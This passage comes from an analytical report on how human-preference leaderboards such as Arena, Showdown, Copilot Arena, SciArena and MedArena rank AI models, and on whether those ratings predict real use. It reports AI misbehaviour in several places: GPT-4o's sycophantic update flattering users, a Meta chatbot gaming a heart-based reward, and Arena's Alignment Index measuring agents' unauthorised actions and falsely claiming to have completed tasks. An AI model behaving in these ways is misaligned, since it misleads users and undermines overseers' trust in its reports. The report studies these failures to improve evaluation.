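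The rules on private testing changed less. Developers may still test several versions, subject to capacity, and withdraw any of them. Arena shares the results and the conversations with the developer. If a tested model is later released, Arena marks its score as preliminary until it has enough fresh votes. The policy doesn't specify how many votes are enough, or whether Arena then discards the old ones. Arena has dropped old votes at least once. According to LMArena's changelog, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards in July 2026 using only votes from 1 July onwards. The changelog doesn't give a reason.

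Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish every private score and to limit each developer to about three versions at a time. Arena has done neither, so a reader who sees a new model in first place still can't tell whether it was the only version tested or the best of 27. Publishing the number of versions would do little harm, since it wouldn't reveal anything about the unreleased models. Publishing all the scores might lead some developers to stop testing on Arena, and visitors would then lose the early access that attracts many of them. A strict limit would also reduce that access.

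Arena now lists the models it retires, after Singh and colleagues found that 205 had effectively disappeared while only 47 were officially marked as removed. Every comparison must include at least one publicly available model, and in at least 20% of comparisons both models must be public. Up to 80% of comparisons can therefore include an unreleased model, so Arena's visitors may be spending much of their effort on private tests whose results they never see.

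### Separating style from substance

A developer can also gain votes by making answers longer and better formatted, which is easier than making them more accurate. Scale AI reports that on Showdown, answers 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) shorter than the competing answer won 20% of the time, while those 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Surge AI complained of similar preferences among Arena's voters.

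Style control tries to remove this advantage. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced it on Arena by adding style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A - \xi_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \dots + \gamma_k z_k)}}$$

Each *z* measures how the two answers differ in one feature, and each γ measures how much voters seem to care about that feature. A computer estimates the γs and the models' strengths together. A model that wins only as often as its long answers would predict gets no extra strength for those wins.

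LMSYS used four features: length, headings, bold text and lists. For length, it divided the difference by the total:

$$z_{\text{length}} = \frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}$$

Twenty extra tokens therefore matter a lot when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens (*z* = 0.33), but hardly at all when they have 500 and 520 (*z* = 0.02). LMSYS then put all the features on a common scale. The estimated effect was 0.249 for length and between 0.019 and 0.031 for each of the other three features. If one unit on that scale is a standard deviation, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good rival would win about 56% of the time, equivalent to a lead of 43 rating points.

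The adjustment changed the 2024 ranking considerably. GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. On Showdown a year later, controlling for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Flash from 5th to 10th. OpenAI's o3, which often left out formatting, rose from 9th to 5th when Scale AI controlled for formatting alone.

LMArena now uses the same technique for biases unrelated to style. Since May 2026 it has counted votes from ordinary chats that the site turns into comparisons partway through. In those votes, people favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. LMArena added a term to the formula to correct for each bias.

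Those two corrections are uncontroversial, because being on the left doesn't make an answer better. Correcting for length is more debatable, because a longer answer may include a warning or worked example that the shorter one left out, and a numbered list is easier to follow during a task such as changing a tyre. If people prefer such answers for good reasons, style control takes away credit that the model has earned. LMSYS acknowledged this, noting that step-by-step reasoning can make an answer both longer and more correct. The formula can't separate voters' preference for length from their preference for the reasoning. The raw win rates on Showdown have the same problem, since some of the models that write long answers may also be better.

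Scale AI also controlled for waiting time and found that people seemed to prefer slower answers, perhaps because they took the delay as a sign of careful thought. But slow models often reason before answering, so the control may have penalised them for better answers as well as for the wait.

The formula can also correct too little, because it adjusts only for the features someone has thought to measure. Neither LMSYS's four features nor Scale AI's three include flattery. A developer who knows the list can try to win votes by making the model more flattering without changing its formatting.

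A platform would learn more from an experiment than from another formula. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials. A platform could show the same answer to some visitors with headings and bold text and to others without, then compare the win rates. Since the words would be the same, the difference would have to come from the formatting. Length is harder to test this way because cutting an answer nearly always removes some content. Such a trial would also show some visitors an altered answer, and the platform ought to tell them so.

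Until then, an evaluator should look at the rankings with and without style control and decide which fits the purpose. If the firm plans to use a model as it comes, the uncontrolled ranking is closer to what its customers will experience, because they will get the style along with the substance. If it plans to instruct the model to answer in three plain sentences, most of the original style will disappear, and a model that ranked high mainly because of its long, neatly formatted answers may be a poor choice.

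## Designs that mix real use with known raters

Some evaluators try to combine the real questions of an open platform with the known raters of a recruited pool. They collect votes inside a product that people already use, limit an open platform to one profession, or use a small expert sample to correct the results of a large, cheap one.

### Showdown: a vote in mid-conversation

The votes for Showdown come from Playground, a free chat app for freelancers on Outlier, Scale AI's data-labelling platform (Gu, 2025, *Introducing SEAL Showdown*). Users chat with a model of their choice, and the app sometimes offers a comparison, which they must accept or skip before seeing any answers. If a user accepts, the current model and an opponent both answer the latest message with their names hidden. The user picks the left answer, the right answer, "both good" or "both bad". The app then shows the names,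 suggests switching to the winner, and continues the conversation from the winning answer. After a tie, it continues from the current model's answer.

If users could read the answers before deciding to skip, they might skip whenever the answers were long or hard to tell apart, and the votes would come mostly from easy cases. Users in a hurry can still skip every time, so the votes probably underrepresent times when people want a quick answer.

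Voting is voluntary and unpaid, according to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025), and the users' reward is free access to expensive models. Unlike crowd workers on a fixed fee, they don't earn more by rushing. They also have some reason to choose well, because they have to continue the conversation from the answer they pick.

One side of every comparison is a model the user had already chosen, which could bias the vote. Scale AI adds a term to the Bradley-Terry formula for the effect of being the current model, but uses the same value for every model. If Claude's regular users are more attached to Claude than GPT-4.1's are to GPT-4.1, the term will correct too little for Claude and too much for GPT-4.1. Scale AI could check this by sometimes showing users two models they hadn't chosen.

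Each verified person can have only one account, which makes it much harder to vote under several names. The privacy complaints that Popular AI describes include Outlier's identity checks. Showdown ranks only publicly available models, keeps each score up for at least 30 days and gives 30 days' notice before removing one, so a developer can't have a bad result quietly withdrawn.

Scale AI waits 60 days before sharing similar data, which stops developers from training on the questions that currently determine the ranking. But people's taste in answers probably changes little in two months, so older data could still help a developer please the same users.

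### Are Showdown's users everyday users?

Gu describes the rankings as representative of a global user base and contrasts them with leaderboards that depend on hobbyists. The users come from more than 100 countries, with about a third in Asia, but 58% are under 35 and only 7% are 55 or older.

Scale AI reports that 89% of the group have a college degree and that more than half have an advanced or professional one, but its categories, which it assigned from résumés, are broader than those labels suggest. The 89% includes current college students, and the "professional" group includes people with a bachelor's degree and a job. Still, only 5% had no education beyond high school, so the group is very educated.

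They are also all contributors to a data-labelling firm. People paid to write and judge AI answers may notice faults that others would miss, or may have learned to like the kind of answer their employer rewards. Weighting by age, as HUMAINE did, or by education wouldn't correct for this, and Showdown's formula counts every comparison equally anyway.

Scale AI's main evidence that its voters are casual users is that about 60% took part in three comparisons or fewer. People with fewer than 20 comparisons cast 95% of the votes, which is a real strength because no small group dominates the ranking. But how often people vote is weak evidence of how interested they are in AI. Most of Arena's early users were probably hobbyists and researchers, and they also took part only a few times each.

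Because Scale AI knows who its users are, it can publish separate rankings by age, country and language, whereas Arena's anonymous votes can't be broken down by age. Gu reports that ChatGPT leads among people aged 30 to 50, while Gemini moves up to tie with Claude and ChatGPT among those over 50. Gemini also joins a three-way tie for first place in Africa and Oceania. Some of these ties may only reflect a shortage of votes, because Showdown places one model below another only if their confidence intervals don't overlap, and the intervals are wide in small groups such as Oceania, which has 2% of the users.

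An AI lab whose subscribers are mostly young graduates could learn a lot from Showdown, but a firm with retired customers should give it less weight, even though people rate the models in an ordinary setting.

### Copilot Arena: programmers who use the answer they vote for

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collects votes on code inside the editor where programmers write it. Its free extension for the code editor VS Code shows two suggestions for continuing the code, each from a different model, one above the other. The programmer votes by accepting one, pressing Tab for the top suggestion or Shift+Tab for the bottom one. Anyone who likes neither keeps typing.

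The researchers didn't check anyone's qualifications, but few people install such an extension unless they program. Unlike a vote on Arena, each vote also puts the chosen code straight into the programmer's file. In three months, 1,642 unpaid users cast 11,604 votes on ten models. The median vote came seven seconds after the suggestions appeared, and some programmers may have deleted the code soon afterwards. The researchers suggest that future versions could measure how much of the code programmers keep.

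There was only about one vote for every 390 suggestions. Many suggestions probably appeared while the programmer was typing something else. Programmers were also less likely to accept either suggestion when they waited longer, so the researchers favoured pairs of models that answered quickly. This cut the median wait from 1.61 seconds to 1.07.

Copilot Arena's ranking differed noticeably from those on other platforms. A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings have the same order and about 0 when they are unrelated. Copilot Arena's ranking correlated at 0.62 with Chatbot Arena's coding ranking and 0.48 with its general one. With at most ten models to compare, the difference between those two figures could easily be due to chance. Copilot Arena's correlations with three standard coding benchmarks were between −0.15 and 0.10.

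The difference in tasks is a likely reason. Everyone on Copilot Arena was working on existing code, and most suggestions had to fit into a gap in it. Only 40% of Chatbot Arena's coding prompts contained any code, and 2.6% involved filling a gap. The kind of program also mattered. The win rate changed by more than 16.6 percentage points in 31% of model pairs when the work was on algorithms rather than websites and their servers, but in only 7% when the code was in Python rather than another language. Both comparisons use small slices of the votes, so some of these changes must be noise.

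But using Copilot Arena isn't quite like ordinary coding either. Most coding tools show only one suggestion, and they show it faster. Chat models are also bad at filling gaps in code unless they get special instructions. The researchers' workaround raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on a test of this skill from 56% to 73%, so a model's rank depends partly on how well the workaround suits it.

### Researchers and clinicians with their own questions

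Two other platforms keep Arena's format but seek voters with particular knowledge. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lets people ask research questions, which two models answer using the same retrieved extracts from scientific papers. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lets clinicians ask medical questions after signing in through Doximity, a professional network for US doctors, or with the number that identifies a licensed American healthcare provider.

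| | SciArena | MedArena |
|---|---|---|
| **Who can vote** | At first 102 selected researchers, later anyone | Clinicians |
| **Check on voters** | A test for unusual voting patterns | A check of US credentials, but not of foreign ones |
| **Votes** | 20,832 | 1,571, from 357 people |
| **What they ask about** | Concepts 33%, the state of research 25%, open problems 23% | Medical knowledge and treatment about a third each, diagnosis about a fifth |
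| **Agreement between voters** | 82%, weighted kappa 0.76 | Unknown, since one clinician judges each pair |

In its first phase, SciArena collected votes from 102 researchers, mostly graduate students, who had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and received an hour's training. It now also counts public votes that pass a test for unusual patterns, but this test can't distinguish an expert from someone who guesses sensibly. SciArena reports 20,832 votes both for the first phase and in total, so it is unclear how many came from the public.

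The 82% comes from the selected researchers. A second researcher from a similar field rejudged 400 comparisons. The researchers also repeated some of their own judgements after at least two weeks and gave the same verdict 94% of the time. They agreed with themselves much more often than with each other, so most of their disagreement probably reflects lasting differences of opinion rather than careless reading. The kappa of 0.76 isn't directly comparable with those for Arena's voters, because a weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses.

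The evidence for the public's votes is weaker. Three of the paper's authors reviewed 150 of them, didn't know enough to judge 17, and called 9% of the rest wrong. However, they were judging whether someone else's vote was reasonable, and a vote can pass that test much more easily than it can match an answer they chose independently.

SciArena's voters seem to read answers differently from the general public. On Search Arena, where ordinary visitors compare answers with web sources, a citation that supported the text helped an answer about as much as an irrelevant one (coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27 in a formula like the one for style control). On SciArena, supporting citations helped (0.155), while irrelevant or contradictory ones hurt (−0.154). An AI model sorted the citations, so some labels will be wrong, but such errors would normally make the difference on SciArena look smaller. This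 is good evidence that knowledgeable voters can provide information that a larger crowd would not.

The rankings also differ. OpenAI's o3 came first on SciArena but ninth on Showdown in September 2025. The scores imply that SciArena's voters would prefer o3 to GPT-4.1 68% of the time, while Showdown's users would prefer GPT-4.1 to o3 56% of the time. The voters' expertise can't explain all of this difference. On Showdown, o3 did worse partly because it often left out formatting, which SciArena removes from every answer. The questions were also very different.

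On MedArena, clinicians ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet near the bottom. Based on the scores, they would prefer GPT-4o about 80% of the time. Adjusting for style narrowed that gap but did not close it. Copilot Arena's programmers had ranked the same Claude model in the top group, above a slightly earlier version of GPT-4o. A firm that used one group's ranking to choose a model for the other could easily have chosen badly.

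MedArena's small number of votes limits what else it can show. Its 12 models form 66 possible pairs, with an average of about 24 votes per pair. Gemini 2.5 Pro led in neurology after winning 8 of 13 comparisons, too few to justify choosing it for neurologists. Clinicians also can't enter confidential patient information, so the platform misses some of the cases where they would most want help.

Clinicians don't necessarily read carefully. Wu and colleagues report that the median vote took 55 seconds. They contrast this with the few seconds they say Arena's users spend, but give no timings for Arena. The typical preferred answer had 4,386 characters and the typical rejected one 3,804, so reading both would take about five minutes at an ordinary pace. Clinicians could start reading while the answers were still appearing, but many must have skimmed.

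Only 153 of their votes came with a reason. About a third of those reasons praised depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy. Accuracy may have come up less often because both answers were usually accurate. But Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a persuasive wrong answer could win, and *I Can't Believe It's Not Safer* supports this concern. It analyses 18,685 preferences from 736 clinicians and finds that models they often preferred could still fail substantially on accuracy and harmfulness. A hospital would therefore need a separate safety check even if every voter were a doctor.

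### Correcting a large crowd sample with a small expert one

An evaluator can also leave the crowd as it is and measure its error. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for combining many machine predictions with a few trusted measurements. The same method can use crowd votes in place of the predictions and expert verdicts as the trusted measurements.

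Suppose the crowd judges 10,000 comparisons between models A and B, and A wins 60%. On another 400 comparisons, the evaluator gets a verdict from both the crowd and an expert. The crowd prefers A on 61% of these, and the experts on 50%. The crowd therefore overrates A by 11 points, and the evaluator subtracts this from the large sample's result:

$$60\% - (61\% - 50\%) = 49\%$$

The crowd gave A 61% on the 400 comparisons and 60% on the other 10,000, so the 400 seem to have been slightly more favorable to A. The large sample lets the evaluator adjust the experts' 50% slightly downward for this chance difference.

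How much this helps depends on how often the crowd and the experts differ. On each shared item, the crowd's verdict minus the expert's is 1, 0 or −1. The square of this is 1 whenever they differ, so the average square is *d*, the share of items on which they differ. Subtracting the square of the average difference, *b*, gives the variance. The standard error of the corrected result is then:

$$\sqrt{\frac{d-b^2}{n}+\frac{c(1-c)}{N}}$$

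Here *n* is the 400 shared items, *N* is the 10,000 others and *c* is the crowd's 60%. If the two groups differ on 15% of items, the standard error is:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.15-0.11^2}{400}+\frac{0.60\times0.40}{10{,}000}}\approx 0.019$$

That is 1.9 percentage points, compared with 2.5 from the 400 expert verdicts alone. If the two groups differ on 35% of items, the figure rises to 2.9 points, and the evaluator would do better to ignore the crowd. In this example, the crowd stops helping when the groups differ on about 25% of items.

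The evaluator can prevent most of the harm by multiplying both crowd figures by a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 0 uses only the expert verdicts, and a weight of 1 applies the full correction. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the result is right on average for any fixed weight, and that a suitable weight makes it at least as precise as the experts alone. *PPI++* (2023) gives a way to choose the weight from the data. The table shows the best case for each level of disagreement, with the number of expert verdicts that would give the same precision without a crowd.

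| Crowd and experts differ on | Standard error, full correction | Standard error, best weight | Expert verdicts needed without the crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| **15% of items** | 1.9 points | 1.8 points | 790 |
| **25% of items** | 2.5 points | 2.2 points | 540 |
| **35% of items** | 2.9 points | 2.4 points | 440 |

At 15%, adding the crowd's votes nearly doubles the value of the 400 expert verdicts. At 35%, the crowd's 10,000 votes add only about as much as 40 more expert verdicts would, so they may not be worth paying for.

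### When the correction is worth making

The method would probably work well for BigCodeArena, where the two programmers who rechecked votes disagreed with 14% and 20% of them. It would have worked badly in Arena's check of GPT-4-Turbo against Llama-2-13B, even though one student agreed with 78% of the votes. That student preferred GPT-4-Turbo 87% of the time, so the student's verdicts varied little and their average was already fairly precise. By a rough calculation that ignores ties, adding any number of votes with the full correction would have made the standard error about 39% larger. Evaluators should therefore check agreement beyond chance, which kappa measures.

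The cheap rater can also be an AI model, as in the example in *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026). On a balanced set of SciArena's votes, the best AI judge, o3, chose the same answer as the human voter 65% of the time. That rate is in the table's bottom row, where the gain is tiny. A newer judge may do better.

Disagreement among the experts also limits how closely a crowd can match them. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study agreed with the majority of their colleagues only 66% of the time, so even a crowd that always sided with the majority would differ from a single lawyer on 34% of items. The evaluator could raise that limit by having several lawyers judge each shared item, but this would use up much of the saving.

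Collecting more crowd votes helps little, because most of the remaining error comes from the 400 shared items. In the example with 15% disagreement and the full correction, cutting the large sample from 10,000 votes to 4,000 would raise the standard error only from 1.9 points to 2.0. Survey statisticians have long studied how to divide a budget in such cases. Mozer (2026) shows in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* that the basic method is the same as one from 1976, a connection Angelopoulos and colleagues had already noted.

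The basic method requires both samples to have the same mix of prompts. Suppose the crowd overrates A by 20 points on hard prompts and by 5 points on the others, and a fifth of the 10,000 prompts are hard. The right correction is 8 points, which lowers A from 60% to 52%. If the evaluator saved the experts' time by giving them only hard prompts, the correction would be 20 points and A would fall to 40%.

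The simplest safeguard is to choose the shared items at random from the same pool as the rest. An evaluator who wants more expert verdicts on hard prompts can correct the hard and easy prompts separately and then combine the results in their true proportions. The same crowd must also judge both samples. If visitors to an open platform cast the 10,000 votes and paid workers judged the 400 shared items, the difference between the workers and the experts wouldn't measure the visitors' error.

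The small sample can come from customers instead of experts if the firm wants to know what its customers prefer. The firm could take a random sample of their questions, have crowd workers judge the answers to all of them, and ask customers to judge the answers to 400 of them as well. The result would estimate what those customers would have said about the whole set. But if only the most enthusiastic customers agreed to take part, the method would correct the crowd's judgments towards the enthusiasts' taste.

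## Testing whether the ratings predict real use

Correcting crowd votes brings them closer to the judgements of experts or customers, but those judgements may not predict real use either. The firm could measure its customers' preferences perfectly and still find that they phone the helpline as often as before. Testing whether ratings predict real use requires comparing them with what people do after they get an answer.

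### What counts as evidence

| Evidence | What the firm could count | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| **Continued use** | Customers who return with new questions | People also return because the first answer failed, or because they enjoy the chat |
| **Tasks completed** | Problems solved without a call to staff | A customer who gives up also stops calling |
| **Errors found later** | Complaints, refunds and corrections in the next month | Nobody notices some errors |
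| **Choices with consequences** | Customers who act on the advice or renew their contracts | Price and habit matter too |

A second panel's preferences don't belong in this table. If the second panel agrees with the first, the preference is probably stable, but both panels may have preferred the same confidently worded wrong answer.

The best way to collect such evidence is an A/B test, in which a company gives different models to randomly chosen groups of users and compares what the groups do. Suppose 20% of customers who use Model A contact the firm again about the same problem within a week, and Model B would cut this to 17%. The firm would need about 2,600 customers per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, whereas it needed only 200 crowd workers to detect a 60 to 40 preference. Ratings are much cheaper than live tests, so it matters how well they predict the results of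 those tests.

### Popular answers and the answers raters like

For *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Quora, Reddit and the Chinese site Zhihu. Vote counts depend heavily on how many people see a question, so the researchers ranked each answer only against others to the same question and sorted the answers into four levels of popularity. They then asked four AI models to write answers aimed at each level. One of the four, DeepSeek-V3.2, also scored all the answers, real and AI-written, for logic, emotional appeal and expression.

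The paper uses "AI preference" to mean the changes that models make to get more votes, not anyone's ratings. The models added claims, evidence and step-by-step reasoning. Among the real answers, however, those with more explicit logic tended to get slightly fewer votes, while those with more memorable expression tended to get more.

A statistical model trained on the AI answers ranked other AI answers by their intended popularity almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.95. On real answers its correlation was −0.07, so it could not predict their popularity. Four AI judges did little better on real answers, with correlations between −0.13 and 0.18. A statistical model trained on real answers reached only 0.36, perhaps because votes also depend on who wrote an answer and when.

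The researchers also paid 100 people at a university to compare 400 pairs of answers, each containing one AI answer and one real one. Every rater judged every pair, choosing which answer they would like or endorse and which looked more human. The table shows how often the majority chose the AI answer.

| How the AI answer was produced | Preferred | Looked more human |
|---|---|---|
| **Written for a target level of popularity** | 60% | 7% |
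| **Written with a real answer as an example** | 63% | 25% |
| **Edited to remove excess explanation** | 67% | 31% |

Raters could often like an answer they thought a machine had written. But the study doesn't show whether their preferences predict votes on the websites. Nobody posted the AI answers there, and the raters never chose between two real answers with different numbers of votes. The researchers also drew real answers from all four levels, so the AI answers may have beaten some that the websites' users hadn't liked either.

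That missing comparison would have been easy to add. If the raters had picked the more popular of two real answers only half the time, their choices would not have predicted the votes. Even a perfect match would have been limited evidence that the ratings predict real use, because an upvote takes almost no effort and doesn't show that anyone used the answer.

### Ratings and live experiments at Meta

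*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from Meta's work to improve the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained annotators chose the more engaging of two replies, and a model that learned from their choices supplied the main reward in training. Meta then ran a seven-day A/B test of each new version. Seven of the eight versions increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. If each version had been equally likely to raise or lower engagement, the chance of seven or more increases would have been 3.5%.

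This result is encouraging for recruited raters, but Meta asked them about engagement, the same thing it later measured. Ratings of accuracy might have predicted engagement less well. The company also made other changes, such as adding image generation, and tested each version before releasing it, so the result can't be attributed entirely to the raters.

Meta gave the annotators' choices more weight than users' own reactions, which Nie and colleagues found noisy even after heavy filtering. The company could also control which replies the annotators compared. It left out pairs that differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the model wouldn't learn to reward those features.

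In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's replies users would give a heart, a reaction that about one message in a thousand receives. They then used the model to score ten versions of the chatbot on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. The versions' average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the rates at which users gave them hearts in live tests.

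The researchers next trained the chatbot to earn hearts. The version with the strongest incentive got 28% more hearts in a live test, but a model trained on annotators' preferences scored it lower on helpfulness. Some versions also learned to end conversations with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" The 0.95 figure came from chatbots that Meta hadn't trained directly for hearts, so it is weak evidence about chatbots that were. The same problem can arise with any rating that developers use as a target.

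Hearts are also only weakly linked to continued use. New users whose rate of sending hearts on the first day was ten points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. If 40% of users normally stayed that long, those odds would mean about 42% did. Ten points is a very large difference for such a rare reaction, and people who send hearts may have liked the chatbot more from the start.

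*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) made the most thorough comparison with live experiments, though it tested automatic scores rather than human raters. The basic score came from a model trained to predict whether a user would come back within six hours. The model rated each new version of an assistant on a fixed set of 4,832 cases. An adjusted score also used other information, including whether the new version belonged to a more or less capable tier of models than the old one.

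Meta calculated both scores before the experiments began. The table covers 113 comparisons from those eight experiments. Of these comparisons, 68 showed a clear change in engagement over seven days.

| | Basic score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear changes predicted** | 72 | 75 |
| **Correct predictions** | 24 | 58 |
| **Predictions in the wrong direction** | 31 | 0 |
| **F1** | 34% | 81% |

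F1 penalises both false alarms and missed changes. For the adjusted score, it is:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correct predictions}}{\text{predicted changes} + \text{actual changes}} = \frac{2 \times 58}{75 + 68} \approx 81\%$$

All 31 predictions in the wrong direction came from comparisons between different tiers. Within a tier, the adjusted score was hardly better than the basic one, at 67% against 63%. A score can therefore work well for comparing versions of similar models and still predict the wrong direction for models of very different capability, which public leaderboards routinely compare.

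Meta's teams also used five other automatic evaluators, a mix of AI judges and rule-based checks. On a separate set of 157 comparisons, their F1 scores ranged from zero to 47%, compared with 72% for a version of the adjusted score. The researchers didn't include a human panel, so the study doesn't show how well one would have scored. A company that keeps its raters' verdicts and its A/B results could test its raters by the same method, as long as it records the verdicts before each experiment starts.

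### Second thoughts after using an answer

None of these live tests shows whether users later discovered that an answer was wrong. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for such discoveries with a browser extension that eight people used for two weeks. The extension prompted them to rate certain chatbot conversations immediately and again when they opened an email on a similar topic, on average 44 hours later.

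In 71 conversations with both immediate and later ratings, trust ratings fell in 32 and rose in eight, while accuracy ratings fell in 20 and rose in three. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, and then learned from one of them that the policy no longer existed, so an immediate rating couldn't have reflected that mistake.

The statistical evidence is weak, however. Of the five qualities the researchers tested, only trust dropped significantly (p = 0.045). If the tests were independent and nothing had changed, at least one would give a result that strong about a fifth of the time. An email on the same topic also doesn't prove that someone used the answer, and one participant said the repeated surveys had made them more critical.

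The person can base the second rating on experience they didn't have when they gave the first, though it is still an opinion. An evaluator could make the second rating more useful by asking what happened as well as how much the person trusts the answer. The firm might ask customers a week later whether the repair worked.

### GPT-4o's flattering update

Real users can also approve of something that is bad for them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through testing.

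OpenAI had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from ChatGPT users as an extra reward in training. It believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. Before the release, it ran an A/B test on a small number of users, who seemed to like the new version. Most of its automated tests also looked good.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers, experienced staff who chat with each model before launch, said the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone. But they didn't specifically report sycophancy, and OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for it. The testers' unease conflicted with the users' approval, and OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval.

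The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, after watching early use and reading feedback, OpenAI had decided that the model's behaviour wasn't acceptable. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI's A/B tests normally measure usage as well as votes, so a short behavioural test can be misleading too. Someone who has quarrelled with a friend may enjoy hearing that the friend was to blame, and return to the model for that reason. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. It published no figures from the test, so outsiders can't tell how strongly users preferred the update or whether they were already tiring of it.

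This case doesn't establish that experts are better judges than users, because the testers had only a vague feeling and OpenAI doesn't say how often such feelings turn out to be wrong. Feedback from the wider public also helped to expose the problem within days. OpenAI lacked a test for a harm that people enjoy, like the checklist that clinicians and lay people later used to find endorsement in GPT-5.6's replies. It has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to block a launch over such concerns even when A/B results look good.

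### Gemini 2.5 Pro in first and twelfth place

Without data on behaviour, readers often check one leaderboard against another, but disagreements are hard to interpret. For example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in HUMAINE, the census-weighted study by Petrova and colleagues, but 12th in Showdown's main ranking in autumn 2025.

| Ranking | Adjusted for style? | Gemini 2.5 Pro's rank |
|---|---|---|
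| **HUMAINE** | No | 1st of 28 |
| **Showdown** | No | Joint 1st of 22 |
| **Showdown** | Yes | 12th of 22 |

The scoring method alone could explain the difference, because Gemini was also first on Showdown before Scale AI applied style control. But it was tied with three other models there, while it had a clear lead on HUMAINE.

Style control changed the ranks of Showdown's 22 models by an average of 3.3 places, compared with 2.8 places for age groups in HUMAINE. The comparison is rough because the two leaderboards have different numbers of models and treat ties differently, but the choice of formula seems to matter about as much as the age of the raters.

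The prompts seem to matter less for Gemini. When Scale AI ranked 18 models separately by type of prompt, Gemini came sixth on coding and ninth on all other prompts. The raters may have had some effect too. Gemini did best among HUMAINE's older participants, and most of Showdown's users are under 35. HUMAINE's data is public, so someone could apply style control to its votes. If Gemini then fell about as far as it did on Showdown, the raters and prompts would explain little of the difference between its two rankings.

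The dates and model versions also differ. Showdown tested a June 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which may not have been the version in HUMAINE. DeepSeek's results can't be compared because HUMAINE's second-placed model was DeepSeek V3, while Showdown's DeepSeek model was R1, which ranked 21st with style control and 13th without it.

Arena is harder to add to this comparison because LMArena's changelog lists new models and changes of method, not past ranks. Arena's prompts include about twice as much coding as Showdown's. Showdown's results suggest that the extra coding would help Gemini slightly, but the preferences of Arena's voters could easily offset that.

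Even if the leaderboards had agreed, that wouldn't have shown that their ratings predict real use. Petrova and colleagues note that Gemini ranked only 13th on HELM, a set of automatic benchmarks, and see this as evidence of a gap between technical accuracy and human preference. That seems reasonable, but neither rank shows which model would have solved more problems for the firm's customers.

### Arena starts to count behaviour

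Arena no longer relies only on votes. In June 2026 it launched Agent Arena, which ranks AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as a command line. According to LMArena, the ranking uses signals such as whether people download the files an agent produces, ask it to try again or express disapproval. Arena also measures steerability, or how well an agent responds to corrections.

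In October Arena added the Alignment Index, which uses real sessions to measure how often agents misbehave. It covers unauthorised actions, false attribution (naming the wrong source for a statement) and deceptive completion (claiming to have finished a task when the agent hasn't). On the preliminary ranking, several OpenAI models were near the top, Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable ninth, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report. Arena says it made the change because fixed tests stop working once models detect that they are being tested.

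These measures fix some weaknesses of voting. Most conversations on Arena end without a vote, but people who never vote still download files and ask for corrections. An agent that falsely says it has fixed a bug may win a vote from someone who doesn't check. A measure of deceptive completion can count that as a failure if Arena detects the false claim.

But a score based on behaviour depends on which behaviour it counts. Arena's first steerability score counted only whether an agent fixed a mistake straight after a correction. Suppose Agent A makes two mistakes in 100 turns and fixes one, while Agent B makes 20 and fixes 18. B would score 90% and A only 50%, even though A got 98 turns right the first time. In September, Arena changed the score to include every turn it can judge. In October, it corrected a similar flaw in its measure of command-line errors, which had given no credit to agents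 that made none. That correction changed the ranking of many models.

The command-line measure now uses an AI judge to decide whether a command failed. The judge is probably an improvement on the simple rules it replaced, which had counted some successful tests as failures, but it can also make mistakes. Arena would need people with programming experience to check a random sample of the judge's decisions.

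Other problems remain. Arena's visitors are still self-selected, and their tasks may not resemble the firm's. Someone may download a file and find the next day that it doesn't work. Developers can train agents to do well on the signals. Arena also still earns money from companies whose models it ranks.

### A check for any published evaluation

1. **Raters and questions.** Compare them with your own users and what they ask. If the evaluator describes neither, you can't know whose preferences the ranking reflects.
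2. **Version and date.** Make sure that you can use the model that people judged, which wasn't possible with the Llama 4 Maverick that came second on Arena.
3. **Scoring.** Look for the result under another reasonable method. If a model moves from 12th to first, don't rely on either rank.
4. **Outcome.** Look for something that happened after the rating, preferably in a randomised test, and check that the test ran long enough for errors to appear.
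5. **Benefit.** Decide whether the outcome is good for users. More time with a chatbot may mean that it is useful, or that it flatters people.
6. **Interests.** Find out who paid, and whether outsiders can see enough of the data to check the result.

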